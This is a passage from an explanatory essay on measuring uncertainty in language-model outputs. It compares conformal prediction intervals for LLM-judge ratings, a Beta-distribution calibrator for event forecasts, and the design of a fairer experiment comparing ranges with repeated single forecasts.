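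Even when the cases are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average across them. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, intervals that contain every easy answer and 80 per cent of the hard ones meet a 90 per cent target, but someone who asks only hard questions would get intervals that contain the answer 80 per cent of the time.

The method can also miss its coverage target in practice. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied nine versions of it to models that rated pieces of text from 1 to 5. For summaries, the share of ranges that contained the human rating was mostly close to the 90 per cent target. On four smaller sets of about 200 reasoning answers each, one version's share was only 69 to 82 per cent. Rounding the bounds to permitted ratings raised this to between 79 and 87 per cent.

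The researchers suggest that the small samples led to poor calibration. But the ranking argument also holds for small samples, which should widen the intervals rather than lower average coverage. A shortfall this large suggests a departure from the procedure, such as using the same cases to fit and correct the intervals. Experimenters should therefore check coverage on new cases even if the method comes with a proof.

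Pooling several models doesn't seem to solve this problem. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) reports that a panel of judges reached 74.0 per cent coverage on one of these sets, compared with 72.65 per cent for a single Qwen model. Sheng and colleagues had already reached 76.5 per cent with a single DeepSeek model and the same version of conformal prediction.

### Turning a forecast into a distribution

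The experimenter can't use conformal prediction in the same way on a range for the chance of rain, because she never observes the true chance. She can only compare the ranges with observed frequencies, as Manchingal and colleagues did for quiz answers. Without any correction, the ranges from their five model variants contained the observed accuracy in 24 of 30 groups of answers. The ranges were narrow enough to single out one answer on 73 to 91 per cent of questions, so the result wasn't merely due to very wide ranges. However, the variants had training data for answering such questions, and a forecaster of new events may not have comparable data.

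In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) calibrate forecasts of future events with a small language model called the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator. It reads a question and another model's stated probability, then produces a distribution over possible probabilities. The mean of this distribution is the new forecast, and its variance measures how unsure the calibrator is about that forecast.

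A Beta distribution has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are 0.20 and 0.07. The calibrator combines five such distributions, so it can represent opinions that form separate clusters.

The calibrator can't learn the right width from outcomes alone. Each event either happens or doesn't, so a narrow distribution and a wide one get the same score if both give it a 60 per cent chance. The researchers therefore also trained the calibrator to match human forecasts. For Metaculus questions, it learned from the spread of different people's forecasts. Polymarket questions used how much the price varied over time, which measures something different from disagreement at one moment.

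They trained it on 7,824 questions and tested it on 1,614 that resolved after the training cutoffs of all the models they used. The table shows results for two of the models that supplied the original forecasts. The simple average uses three answers from Claude and ten from Llama. Platt scaling corrects each forecast with a single curve fitted to past outcomes.

| Forecast | Claude Sonnet 4: Brier score | Claude Sonnet 4: ECE | Llama 3.3 70B: Brier score | Llama 3.3 70B: ECE |
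|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated probability | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| Simple average | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.151 | 0.099 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.139 | 0.051 |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.138 | 0.054 |
| Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.135 | 0.045 |

The calibrator's mean was more accurate than the simple average. But Platt scaling, which produces no range, achieved about four fifths of the calibrator's improvement over a single stated probability, so most of the gain came from ordinary recalibration. Only 17 per cent of the test events happened, so a constant forecast of 0.17 would have scored 0.141, better than either model's stated probabilities or their averages. A calibrator given the question but no forecast scored 0.140, barely better than the constant forecast.

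The calibrator had a clearer advantage on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a different prediction market. There, Platt scaling raised the ECE of Qwen3-32B's forecasts from 0.097 to 0.148, while the calibrator lowered it to 0.059. As with conformal prediction, a correction learned from one set of questions can make forecasts worse on another, though the calibrator transferred better because its input included each question.

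### Whether wider ranges go with larger errors

Dai and colleagues also tested three ways to predict which forecasts would have bad Brier scores. The confidence that models stated in words or numbers predicted this poorly. The variance of repeated answers predicted it better, but did not distinguish among the most uncertain forecasts. The variance of the calibrator's distribution rose more consistently with the error, as did the spread of human forecasts.

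Part of this result follows from the mathematics, because even a perfect forecaster's squared errors are larger on average when she forecasts near 0.5. The variance of a Beta distribution with mean *m* is

*m*(1 − *m*) / (*a* + *b* + 1)

The numerator of the variance is the expected squared error of a calibrated forecast of *m*. If *a* + *b* were the same for every question, the variance would predict the Brier score well without adding any information to the forecast. To test whether the width adds information, the researchers would have to compare events with the same mean.

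A wider range with the same mean doesn't necessarily come with a worse score. Suppose a model forecasts a 60 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days. The true chance might be 60 per cent every day, or it might be 30 per cent on half the days and 90 per cent on the other half. In either case, rain is expected on 60 days and the expected Brier score is 0.24.

The width of a range predicts extra error only if the forecasts are less well calibrated when the ranges are wide. For example, events with a mean forecast of 0.8 might happen 80 per cent of the time when the range is narrow but only 60 per cent when it is wide. The wide group's expected Brier score would then be 0.28. An experimenter who discovered this could lower the score to 0.24 by replacing 0.8 with 0.6 for that group, so a useful width can also improve the single-number forecast.

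### What a decision-maker learns from each

If someone has to decide now and cares only about her average gain, a calibrated average is all she needs. Suppose a bet wins her one point if it rains and loses her one if it doesn't. With an average 60 per cent chance of rain, her expected gain is 0.2 points, whether the true chance is always 60 per cent or is equally likely to be 30 or 90 per cent.

The range matters if she can wait for better information. If she could first find out whether the chance was 30 or 90 per cent, she would bet only when it was 90. She would gain 0.8 points half the time, or 0.4 on average, which is 0.2 more than she would average by betting without finding out. If the chance were exactly 60 per cent, she would learn nothing more about it by waiting.

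The range also matters when the same unknown affects many bets. If the chance of rain is 60 per cent each day, an insurer who covers 100 days should expect about 60 wet ones. But if the chance is either 30 per cent every day or 90 per cent every day, she should prepare for about 30 or about 90. Manchingal and colleagues make a similar point about averaging their variants' predictions: variants that disagree strongly can produce the same average as variants that all give uncertain predictions.

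The benefits of a range depend on its width reflecting how much information is missing. The spread of repeated answers often doesn't reflect this, because answers based on the same mistake agree. The bounds a model states itself could account for uncertainty that repetition can't reveal, but the intervals models give for numerical quantities suggest that these bounds may also be too narrow.

### Midpoints compared with averages

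Someone who needs a single number can take the midpoint of a range. Sheng and colleagues compared midpoints with averages on the same texts, although for ratings and not for the probabilities of events. The averages weighted the possible ratings by the model's token probabilities, and the midpoints came from conformal prediction intervals.

When GPT-4o mini rated the fluency of summaries, the mean squared difference from human ratings was 3.41 for the average and 0.44 for the midpoint. The rank correlation was only slightly higher for the midpoint, at 0.330 against 0.319. For coherence, using the midpoint reduced the mean squared difference from 1.64 to 0.79 but barely changed the rank correlation.

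This comparison favors the midpoints, because the intervals had been corrected for the model's errors using human ratings and the averages had not. The averaged fluency ratings were off by a mean of 1.73 points. If nearly all those errors were in the same direction, adding a constant 1.73 would have reduced the squared error to about 0.41, slightly better than the midpoint. The gain may therefore have come from the human ratings rather than from using an interval.

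### A direct test on future events

Dai and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison for events, because they score the average of repeated forecasts and the mean of a distribution on the same questions. But the distribution comes from a second model that learns from thousands of past outcomes, while the average isn't corrected. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether asking a model for a range works better than asking it for a number several times.

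A fairer test would use the same model, future events and number of answers for both methods. For each event, the experimenter would ask for a single probability in ten separate conversations and for a lower and an upper probability in ten others. She would average the ten single probabilities and, separately, the midpoints of the ten ranges. She would then recalibrate both sets of forecasts in the same way on half the events, score them on the other half, and repeat with the halves swapped.

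The test would need many events. If the two forecasts typically differed by 5 percentage points, the difference between their squared errors would have a standard deviation of about 0.045 per event. With 2,000 unrelated events, the standard error would be 0.001, small enough to detect a difference in Brier score of about 0.002, which is half of what Alur and colleagues gained by averaging ten runs. With 500 events, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.004.

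To test the widths, she would group events with similar forecasts and compare those with wide ranges to those with narrow ones. She would do the same with the spread of the ten single probabilities. The better measure of doubt is the one that more reliably identifies the groups whose forecasts are furthest from the observed frequencies. She could also check which measure better predicts how far a market price moves before the event resolves, since a forecast based on little information should change more as news arrives.

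She also needs to compare the model's ranges with a simple baseline. She could build one by adding the same margin to both sides of the average forecast for each event, choosing the margin so that both sets of ranges have the same average width. If the model's ranges contain the observed frequencies no more often than the fixed-margin ranges do, varying the width between events has added nothing.
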